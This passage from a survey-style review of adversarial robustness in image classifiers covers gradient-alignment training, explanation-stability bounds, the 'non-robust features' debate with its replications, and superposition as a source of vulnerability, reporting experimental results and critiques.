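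The second network may also have simply inherited its robustness from its teacher. Noack and colleagues replied that it sometimes did better than the teacher. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ limit of 0.25, it scored 41.2% and the teacher 32.1%. At a limit of 0.30, it scored 11.5% and the teacher 5.5%, but the network with shuffled targets also beat the teacher, with 7.6%. They never proposed the method as a practical defence, since it needs a robust network to begin with.

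### Rewarding alignment without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, wanted targets that owed nothing to adversarial training. Their loss has no term for size, and it covers the gradient of every class score:

loss = classification loss + λ · sum over classes k of [ 1 − cos(gradient of score k, target k) ]

They tried four kinds of target. In the three simple ones, the target for "horse" points from the current image towards a representative horse: one arbitrary training photograph, the average of all the horse photographs, or the nearest horse in a limited sample.

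The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. To do this, it estimates the direction in which a noisy image x becomes more probable. Bayes' rule turns two such estimates into a target:

gradient of log p(horse | x) = gradient of log p(x | horse) − gradient of log p(x)

The right-hand side is the direction that makes x more probable as a picture of a horse, minus the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of anything. Ganz and colleagues used a medium noise level. With too little noise, the estimates of the two directions nearly cancel, and with too much, their difference has little to do with the image.

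They tested the networks with AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes its four parts: two versions of projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for the decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. The L2 limit was 0.5 throughout. The L∞ limit was 8/255, except on STL, a set of 96-by-96 photographs, where it was 4/255. With diffusion targets, the percentages of correct answers were:

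| Data and network | Training | Unaltered | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Aligned gradients | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 74.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
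| | Adversarial, L2 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 23.3 |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 54.9 | 46.3 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Aligned gradients | 55.9 | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.0 |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 52.9 | 26.3 | 14.6 |

Ordinary training scored below 1% under attack in all of these settings, so the gains are large. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the aligned network was still 5 points behind L2 adversarial training against L2 attacks, and 14 points behind L∞ adversarial training against L∞ attacks. It clearly beat adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, and with a transformer trained from scratch on a small data set. Adversarial training is known to struggle in both settings. The aligned network also scored higher than L2 adversarial training when the L2 limit doubled to 1.0 (30.4% versus 18.8%).

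AutoAttack is a strong test, and its gradient-free part makes it less likely that gradient masking produced these figures. But it uses the same settings for every defence, so it is not an adaptive attack. This limits the evidence, because Zhang and colleagues used an adaptive attack to break a defence whose gradients also looked meaningful. Noack and colleagues' evidence is even weaker, since they used only one type of attack.

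Ganz and colleagues also varied λ. As they raised it, strongly attacked images looked more like the attack's target class, and robust accuracy rose. This result is expected if alignment causes robustness, but a larger λ would also strengthen any side effect of the training.

### Appearance, size and smoothness

Ganz and colleagues stress that they penalise the direction of the gradient regardless of its size. Their loss uses a cosine, which ignores size, but training on it can still change the gradient's size. In the earlier example, the gradient has a useful part of length 1 and a static-like part of length 3. The easiest way to improve its direction is to shrink the static-like part. If that part falls to 0.2, the length of the whole gradient drops from 3.2 to about 1.0.

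In that case alignment would still have caused the robustness, but only by making the gradient smaller. A developer could shrink the gradient directly, without considering how it looks. Ganz and colleagues did not report gradient sizes, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from smaller gradients.

Penalising gradient size directly seems to work better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on gradient size alone. It scored 77.7% on unaltered images and 39.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the 42.1% of their adversarially trained network. The aligned network of Ganz and colleagues had similar accuracy on unaltered images but scored only 24.0% under the same attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the size-penalised network trained for three times as many passes through the data, and its penalty used the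 L1 norm, the right norm for L∞ attacks.

The same group compared the two objectives on full-size ImageNet within one project. To reward appearance alone, they used the cosine between the gradient of a likely class and a map of the image's edges. This gave the 35% robust accuracy reported in the previous section, well below what the size penalty achieved. They took the 35% as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is at least good evidence that an objective about the gradient's direction can help on large images, but the edge loss, like the loss of Ganz and colleagues, does not constrain the gradient's size.

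In a failed version of the experiment, they rewarded edges in the saliency map, which shows the largest absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. The network learned to produce edge-like maps, but the gradient kept switching between positive and negative over short distances, and the network was not robust. A person looking at the map would have seen the object's outline but not the sign changes. When they rewarded edges in the signed gradient instead, the gradient became smooth as well as edge-like, and the network gained robustness.

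The smoothness of the network's activation function also matters. Many networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. A ResNet-50 trained with a size penalty reached only 6.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet with ReLU, but 30.0% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave similar results with both (31.6% with ReLU and 32.6% with GeLU). This may be why earlier researchers found size penalties disappointing. Noack and colleagues used ReLU in their MNIST network, so their size-only comparison may understate what a size penalty can do, although ReLU could have hampered their alignment term too.

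The diffusion targets add another kind of smoothness. At a medium noise level, they approximate the gradients of an ideal classifier for noisy images. The output of such a classifier can change only slowly as the image changes, for the same reason that randomized smoothing works. Ganz and colleagues rejected earlier methods that copied gradients from a robust teacher, because these rely on prior adversarial training. Their best targets don't rely on it, but may still carry over some of the robustness of a smoothed classifier.

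Their paper contains no target that is equally smooth but meaningless. The class averages come closest. The average of thousands of photographs is a blur, and subtracting the current image from it leaves a faint negative of that image. On ResNet-18, these targets gave 47.3% accuracy under L2 attack, not far below the 55.4% from the diffusion model. But they still point towards the right class, so they are not a true control.

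The vision transformer trained with the same class averages scored 13.7% under L2 attack and 0.2% under L∞ attack. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye that the transformers trained on the simple targets had more aligned gradients than an ordinary one, so alignment did not guarantee robustness there. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) had already reported that networks adversarially trained with a very small perturbation limit had recognisable gradients without high robustness.

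There is a mathematical reason to expect such cases. As the previous section explained, adding one shared function to every class score changes all the gradients but none of the answers. The class averages resemble one another, so for any image, the ten target gradients point in roughly similar directions. A shared function that pulls all ten gradients towards an overall average could therefore remove much of the alignment loss and leave the network as easy to fool as before. The ResNet-18 evidently didn't rely on this shortcut alone, but the loss would allow a network to do so.

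### Larger tasks and later work

The gains shrink on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, Ganz and colleagues trained with diffusion targets and reached 25.2% accuracy under L2 attack and 5.5% under L∞ attack, compared with 2.4% and zero for ordinary training. The edge experiment is better evidence that the effect extends to large images.

*DeepDefense* (2025) returns to the idea of making a network's gradients point along its input, and applies it at every layer. Its theoretical guarantee covers only changes at right angles to the input. If the gradient points exactly along the input, such changes leave the loss the same to a first approximation. But an attacker would choose a change along the gradient, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

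*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still cites Ganz and colleagues for the claim that promoting alignment can increase robustness. It also points to a possible cost. Model inversion attacks use a trained model to reconstruct what its private training data looked like, and in earlier work models were more vulnerable to them when their gradients were better aligned with the surface on which real images lie. (That work defined alignment somewhat differently.)

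On this evidence, training for recognisable gradients usually makes image classifiers more robust, and the shuffling and edge experiments suggest that the gradients' direction contributes to this. None of the experiments shows that classifiers are more robust because people can recognise the gradients.

### Keeping the explanation stable

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, made a different claim: if an attack cannot change a network's explanation much, it cannot change the answer. An explanation here is a map I(x, k) that divides the score of class k among the parts of image x. For an attack that turns x into x′ and the correct answer y into a wrong answer z, they measure the change in the maps of both classes:

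D = ½ [ ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, z) − I(x′, z)‖₁ ]

They prove that every successful attack must satisfy

D ≥ ½ [ score of y at x − score of z at x ]

The proof assumes that the entries of a map add up to the class score, so when a score changes, the entries must change by at least as much in total. Suppose "cat" scores 8 and "dog" scores 3. For the answer to change, the fall in "cat" plus the rise in "dog" must be at least 5. The two maps must then change by at least 5 in total, so D must be at least 2.5. If training keeps D below 2.5 for every permitted change, no permitted change can switch the answer from "cat" to "dog".

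The argument is sound, but it doesn't require the map to be understandable. A map with the whole class score in one corner and zeros everywhere else would satisfy the assumption. Keeping that map stable would mean keeping the scores stable, which is already close to what robust training does.

Boopathy and colleagues' training method adds the worst value of D within the limit to the ordinary classification loss. They emphasise that it works without an adversarial classification loss. But it still searches for a damaging change to each training image, so it doesn't separate interpretability from adversarial training the way Ganz and colleagues tried to.

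They tested two versions with a 200-step gradient attack on 200 images per data set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two versions were 27.0% and 29.0% accurate under attack, against 17.0% for adversarial training. That baseline is low, since Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% in 2017, though with a different network. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training did better, with 28.5% against 21.5% for one version. On Restricted ImageNet at 2/255, that version beat adversarial training by 57.0% to 45.5%, but was 13 points less accurate on unaltered images. Stabilising only the correct class's map gave just 6.5% on the larger CIFAR-10 network, as the bound would suggest, since an attacker can raise another class's score without changing that map.

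Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, disputed the wider idea that the stability of a classifier's explanations is correlated with the stability of its answers. They added a term to adversarial training that made explanations more or less sensitive to random noise. They then attacked each image to make its explanation resemble another image's, and measured the remaining distance between the two explanations. In a small CIFAR-10 network, this distance varied sixfold, while robust accuracy stayed between 34.9% and 35.3%.

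This evidence is weaker than it looks. The distance before the attack varied almost as much, and the attack closed about 60% of it in every case. Chen and colleagues suspect that the starting distance explains their result. Some of their Fashion-MNIST networks also scored higher under attack than on unaltered images. A worst-case attack could not produce this result, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The results also do not contradict the bound, because their main explanation method multiplies the gradient by the input, and those maps need not add up to the class score.

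## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like static, and robust training removes much of it. But some of the static may be useful to the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the label, although people can't see them and a small change to the image can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, so it learns these along with ears and tails. An attacker can then replace the invisible evidence for "cat" with invisible evidence for "dog", which doesn't require a flaw in the network.

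On this view, the same patterns make a network both easy to fool and hard to explain.

### Many weak clues

Tsipras and colleagues had already described an artificial task built to contain such a pattern. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

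With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so

probability that the average has the right sign = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

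Now suppose an attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, which is small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average of the weak features is now centered three of its standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. It has the right sign with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. The shift is too small to change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

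Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do very well at this task both with and without an attacker. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. x₁ points to the wrong class on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, because it errs on only 1% of all inputs. On the rest, it must follow the weak features over x₁. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like inputs from the opposite class whose x₁ is wrong, so the classifier misclassifies at least four fifths of them, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

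The shifted inputs may not be adversarial examples at all. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that they do not meet its definition in a version of the task with two features. With the numbers above, the weak features typically favour the wrong label after the shift by odds of tens of millions to one, while x₁ favours the right label by only 19 to 1, so someone who knew the true probabilities would also change their answer. The new answer counts as an error only because the threat model includes the assumption that a shift of 0.06 can't change the correct label.

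The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not apply to real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is not intrinsic to image classification, because test sets rarely contain images from different classes that are close together. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

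### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, they measure

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [ minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful if the first average is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change. In the example with 10,000 weak features, their scaled average is a useful, non-robust feature because its usefulness is 0.95 but its robust usefulness is −0.95. For x₁, the values are 0.90 and 0.84. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so x₁'s greater robustness gives it no advantage.

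For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a simple relation:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (norm of the feature's weights)

Against an L∞ attacker, the relevant norm is the L1 norm, as in the first section. The scaled average has an L1 norm of about 31.6, so an attack with ε = 0.06 lowers its usefulness by 1.9, from 0.95 to −0.95.

Ilyas and colleagues used another artificial task to connect these features to gradients. Two classes form clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, and the most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. If μ is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the weights are (1, 20) and the classifier is 98.7% accurate. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second direction, although the class centres differ mainly along the first. A change of length 0.25 can move a point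 from the centre of its class to the decision boundary.

Robust training in effect raises the small variance, which turns the gradient towards the line between the class centres. If the gradient lay exactly along that line, reaching the boundary would take a change of length 1.02, but accuracy would be only 85%. The gradient's turn towards this line may be one reason why robust networks' gradients resemble the difference between classes. However, results from such models may not hold for real data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on data of this kind, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which does not happen on CIFAR-10.

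### Training on images filtered for robust features

Ilyas and colleagues looked for these features in real photographs by altering the training images without changing the training method. They started with a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels until the robust network's last-layer activations matched those for x. They gave the altered image x's label. Features the robust network doesn't respond to should stay roughly as they were in the random image, where they have no connection with x's label.

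They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's activations. The percentages of correct answers on the original test set were:

| Training | Unaltered | L2, 0.25 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
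| Ordinary, on images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training data raised accuracy at the smaller limit from about 4% to 48%, and attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not reduce it further. Adversarial training still gave much higher accuracy, especially at the larger limit. Part of the gap arose because the new network was trained on filtered images but tested on ordinary ones. On unseen images that had gone through the same filter, it scored about 62% at the smaller limit.

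### Training on images that look mislabelled

To build their other data set, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong.

In one version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so pictures of cats had the label "deer". A new network could learn to answer "deer" from the visible cat or from the invisible patterns that had made the first network answer "deer". Testing it on an unaltered photograph of a cat, which contains both a visible cat and the invisible patterns typical of cats, would show which it had learned. The network would answer "deer" if it had learned from the visible shapes and "cat" if it had learned from the invisible patterns.

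The new network gave the correct answer for 43.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and the answer that the visible shapes would suggest for 16.2%. On Restricted ImageNet, it was correct for 64.4%. When the target class was random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Chance accuracy is about 10% on both datasets.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the fixed-order set by attacking a robust network, which such small changes rarely fool. The network trained on these images classified only 5.8% of the test set correctly and followed the visible shapes for 65.5%. So the result depends on what the perturbations contain. *Distill*, an online journal, published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters had reproduced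 the mislabelled-image results.

### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

The random-target result is weaker evidence for invisible patterns than the fixed-order result, because visible features can leak into the data. Visible shapes start out unrelated to the random labels, but an attack that aims for "dog" may make an image very slightly more dog-like. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-target data set using only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. On the fixed-order set, the same method reached only 6.81%, which is worse than chance. Goh concluded that invisible patterns could plausibly explain most of the fixed-order result.

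*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, along with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. The wrong labels still contained some of what the first network had learned, and the second network learned it from them, a process called distillation. In a more extreme case, a network trained only on pictures of clothes, labelled with a digit classifier's outputs, recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

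Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that passing on features was exactly their hypothesis, and that a network that inherited useless features would fail on real images. Part of Wallace's objection also doesn't apply to the fixed-order set, because the true class alone determines the label there. The choice of label therefore can't reveal what the first network confuses, and that information has to come from the perturbation.

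Goh's other comment identified a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even if no invisible pattern predicts the label. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but argued that their experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation. An attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so a new network trained on the attacked data would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

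*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that does not require invisible patterns in the data. It describes real images as lying on a surface, where "up" and "down" are directions in which real images hardly vary. According to the paper, a network bends its decision boundary to run just below the surface where the images show cats and just above it where they show guacamole. An attack pushes cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it. A second network trained on the pushed images, with their new labels, has to put its boundary in roughly the same place, so it classifies unaltered images correctly.

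This fits the retraining results about as well as invisible patterns do. But the model would also need to explain why networks with different designs share the same weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on one fixed-order set and found that those that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the original network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to how networks store features, which is the subject of the next section.

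### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time. They produced the same wrong answer in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

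Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-order experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows how often the new network gave the correct class, and how often it gave the class that the visible shapes suggested:

| Perturbations | Correct class (%) | Class suggested by visible shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, L∞ | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Non-transferring attack, L∞ | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary attack, L2 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
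| Non-transferring attack, L2 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new network learned almost nothing about real images from the non-transferring perturbations. These perturbations are bugs specific to one network. Nakkiran argues that such bugs are abundant, even though ordinary attacks tend to find features.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that do. They added that networks trained on their fixed-order set relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible shapes. Nakkiran's results support this for L2 attacks, but the L∞ attack gave the opposite result, with 40.4% for the visible shapes and 23.7% for the invisible patterns. Real images seem to contain useful patterns that attacks exploit, but how heavily networks rely on them over visible shapes depends on the attack.

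### Later tests

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether these patterns help networks that learn without labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained networks to match different views of the same image (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. A linear probe measured how well the resulting activations predicted the class.

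With robust images, the probe kept at least 79% of the accuracy it had with natural images, whatever the training method. With non-robust images, it kept as little as 31%, although those images worked well for ordinary training with labels. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features.

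That conclusion depends on what "real" means. Ilyas and colleagues required only that a feature predict the label. Keeping a faint pattern does little to help a network learn to fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the label very well. The results are therefore consistent with the original claim that these patterns are useful, but they make it less likely that every capable vision system must depend on them.

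Li and colleagues also questioned the robust training set. Under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5, a network trained on their version of the set with ordinary labels scored 18.9%, not far below the original 21.85%. When they trained without labels, the robustness almost disappeared. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even bigger gap between ordinary training on robust images (2.0%) and adversarial training (61.6%) at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features, which would help explain the gap.

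Crawford and colleagues also measured how often attacks exploit bugs rather than features. They tested each adversarial example on four other networks trained the same way. If these networks' outputs also shifted, the attack had probably changed a feature that they all used. The smallest successful attacks on ordinary networks often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed shared features.

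After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong target label, while 85.7% of examples designed not to transfer were classified correctly again. Adversarial training made both kinds of attack harder, so its benefits may come partly from removing bugs unrelated to which features a network uses.

Medical images seem to contain such patterns too. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelled-image experiment on five data sets. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest images with and without pneumonia, where chance is 50%. The researchers chose target classes at random, so Goh's objection about leakage applies, and some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

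Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when Mouton and colleagues degraded the slides with blur, noise and similar effects, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered natural images, including some that robust networks classify correctly. A pattern can therefore predict the label on average and still mislead a network on some images.

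### Does "non-robust" mean "incomprehensible"?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". This inference needs another premise, because a feature's brittleness depends on what the threat model permits, not on what people can perceive or understand.

Tsipras and colleagues had come close to stating it: people should be unaffected by the permitted changes, because researchers choose the limits with that in mind. Let h(x) be everything a person sees in image x. The premise is then

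h(x + δ) = h(x) for every permitted δ

If a person can read a feature just by looking, its value depends only on h(x). A permitted change doesn't change h(x), so it can't reverse the feature. People therefore can't see any feature that a permitted change can reverse.

This argument is valid, but its premise is too strong. A distance limit is meant only to preserve the correct answer, and a person can notice a change without changing their answer. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel by about 74 brightness steps in all three colours. If a label depended on a bright dot in one corner, that feature would be readable but not robust, because anyone could see the dot but an attacker could erase it within this limit.

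People may be able to understand a feature they can't see. Suppose one camera took all the cat pictures and another took all the dog pictures, and the cat pictures are on average four brightness steps lighter. Few people would notice, but the difference is easy to measure and explain. An L∞ attacker with a limit of 8/255 could reverse the difference. The average of 10,000 weak features in the artificial task is just as easy to describe.

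*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) nearly equates non-robust features with features that people can't recognise. But it also reports an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied single perturbations that work on many images. These are closer to human perception than perturbations made for a single image, because their effect is concentrated in meaningful local regions and doesn't depend on exact position. They also carry less information that helps a new network classify real images, so the study is better evidence that people can partly understand attacks than that they can partly understand useful non-robust features.

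A robust feature may also be unreadable, so the argument does not work in reverse. A large black-and-white barcode across a photograph would survive any change of 8/255, but people could not read the label from it. The robust classifiers described earlier, which label many unrecognisable images as "bird", may use features of this kind.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as a network relies on non-robust features, its explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This is convincing for visual explanations. A heat map that shows only ears and whiskers would leave out part of the evidence the network used, and training the map to look tidier would hide the omission. But a measurement or a written description could still be both faithful and understandable, as the camera example shows.

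Limiting a network to features that people can see would block attacks that rely on invisible ones, but it would not remove bugs. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, the only feature was an obvious one, whether the image was black or white. The pixels had slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although the same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

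## How storing many features in few dimensions creates weaknesses

Nakkiran's experiment with black-or-white images showed that some of the weakness comes from how a network handles its features, not from which features the data contain. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An attacker may then be able to change one feature by changing others.

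### Superposition and interference

We can treat a layer's activations as a point h in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many interpretability researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in this space. If there are M features, and feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, then

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A later layer can estimate the strength of feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, this readout is

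vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the correct value. The second is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. Interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. A layer in superposition stores more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add that each feature's strength must still be approximately recoverable.

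Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most of the aᵢ are then zero, so the interference is small. But an attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

Suppose a model stores four classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The model adds up the directions, weighted by the evidence, to get

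h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄)

It then takes the inner product of h with each direction to get the class scores. Class 1 scores x₁ − x₃ and class 2 scores x₂ − x₄, so class 1 leads class 2 by

x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄

For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), one unit of evidence for class 1, the lead is 1. All four inputs affect it equally, so the best L2 attack spreads its change over all of them. A change of length ε moves each input by ε/2 and reduces the lead by 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the lead is gone. The input is now (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and class 1 still has three times as much evidence as any other class. With a slightly larger change, the model answers class 2, which is wrong. (If evidence can't be negative, the attacker has to leave x₄ alone and needs a change of about 0.58.)

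If the model has four dimensions instead, with the four directions at right angles, each score equals the evidence for its class and the lead is x₁ − x₂. The best attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and the lead disappears at ε = 0.707, where the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The evidence for the two classes is tied at that point, and beyond it class 2 is the correct answer, so this model has no adversarial examples.

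### Toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had only two dimensions for five features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two opposite pairs, as in the example above, and dropped the fifth. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

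These networks compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units with a weight matrix W, then try to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which filters out some of the interference. Each row of WᵀW gives the contribution of every input feature to one rebuilt feature. The first row would be (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition, but with it the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can then shift all the corresponding inputs at once, each in the direction that helps the attack. As before, many weak contributions add up, but here they are by-products of compression. Elhage and colleagues point out that unlimited training data might not remove them, since superposition can be the best solution for a small network.

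The overlaps can't be small everywhere. If M directions of length 1 share d dimensions, the squared entries in a row of WᵀW add up to at least M/d on average. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that average is at least 5, compared with 1 for directions at right angles. If we ignore the ReLU, an L2 attacker can therefore move a typical readout at least √5 (about 2.2) times as far as if the directions were at right angles.

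Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with L2 changes of 10% of the average input length. They calculated the best attacks directly from the weights because gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse inputs, where most of the ReLU outputs were stuck at zero. As they made the features sparser, superposition increased, and vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

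In a later forum debate, a critic objected that the experiment shows only a correlation. When a network has to learn more features, an attacker has more features to exploit, whether or not their overlap makes the network vulnerable. The critic also noted that in many networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant raises the measured number of features per dimension without changing any answer. Another participant replied that this doesn't apply to the toy models, because they use the same weights to compress and rebuild the input, which fixes the scale of the weights. That seems right, but it also means that the measure doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers.

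In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments by training 30 models, at different levels of sparsity, to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. They attacked each model with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid gradient masking. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, because sparser inputs leave more ReLU outputs at zero, which blocks the attack.

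They then tried the reverse, training new models at each level of sparsity on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. This partly answers the critic, since both models learned from data with the same sparsity. But it doesn't show that the reduced overlap produced all of the robustness, and the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their superposition alone would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

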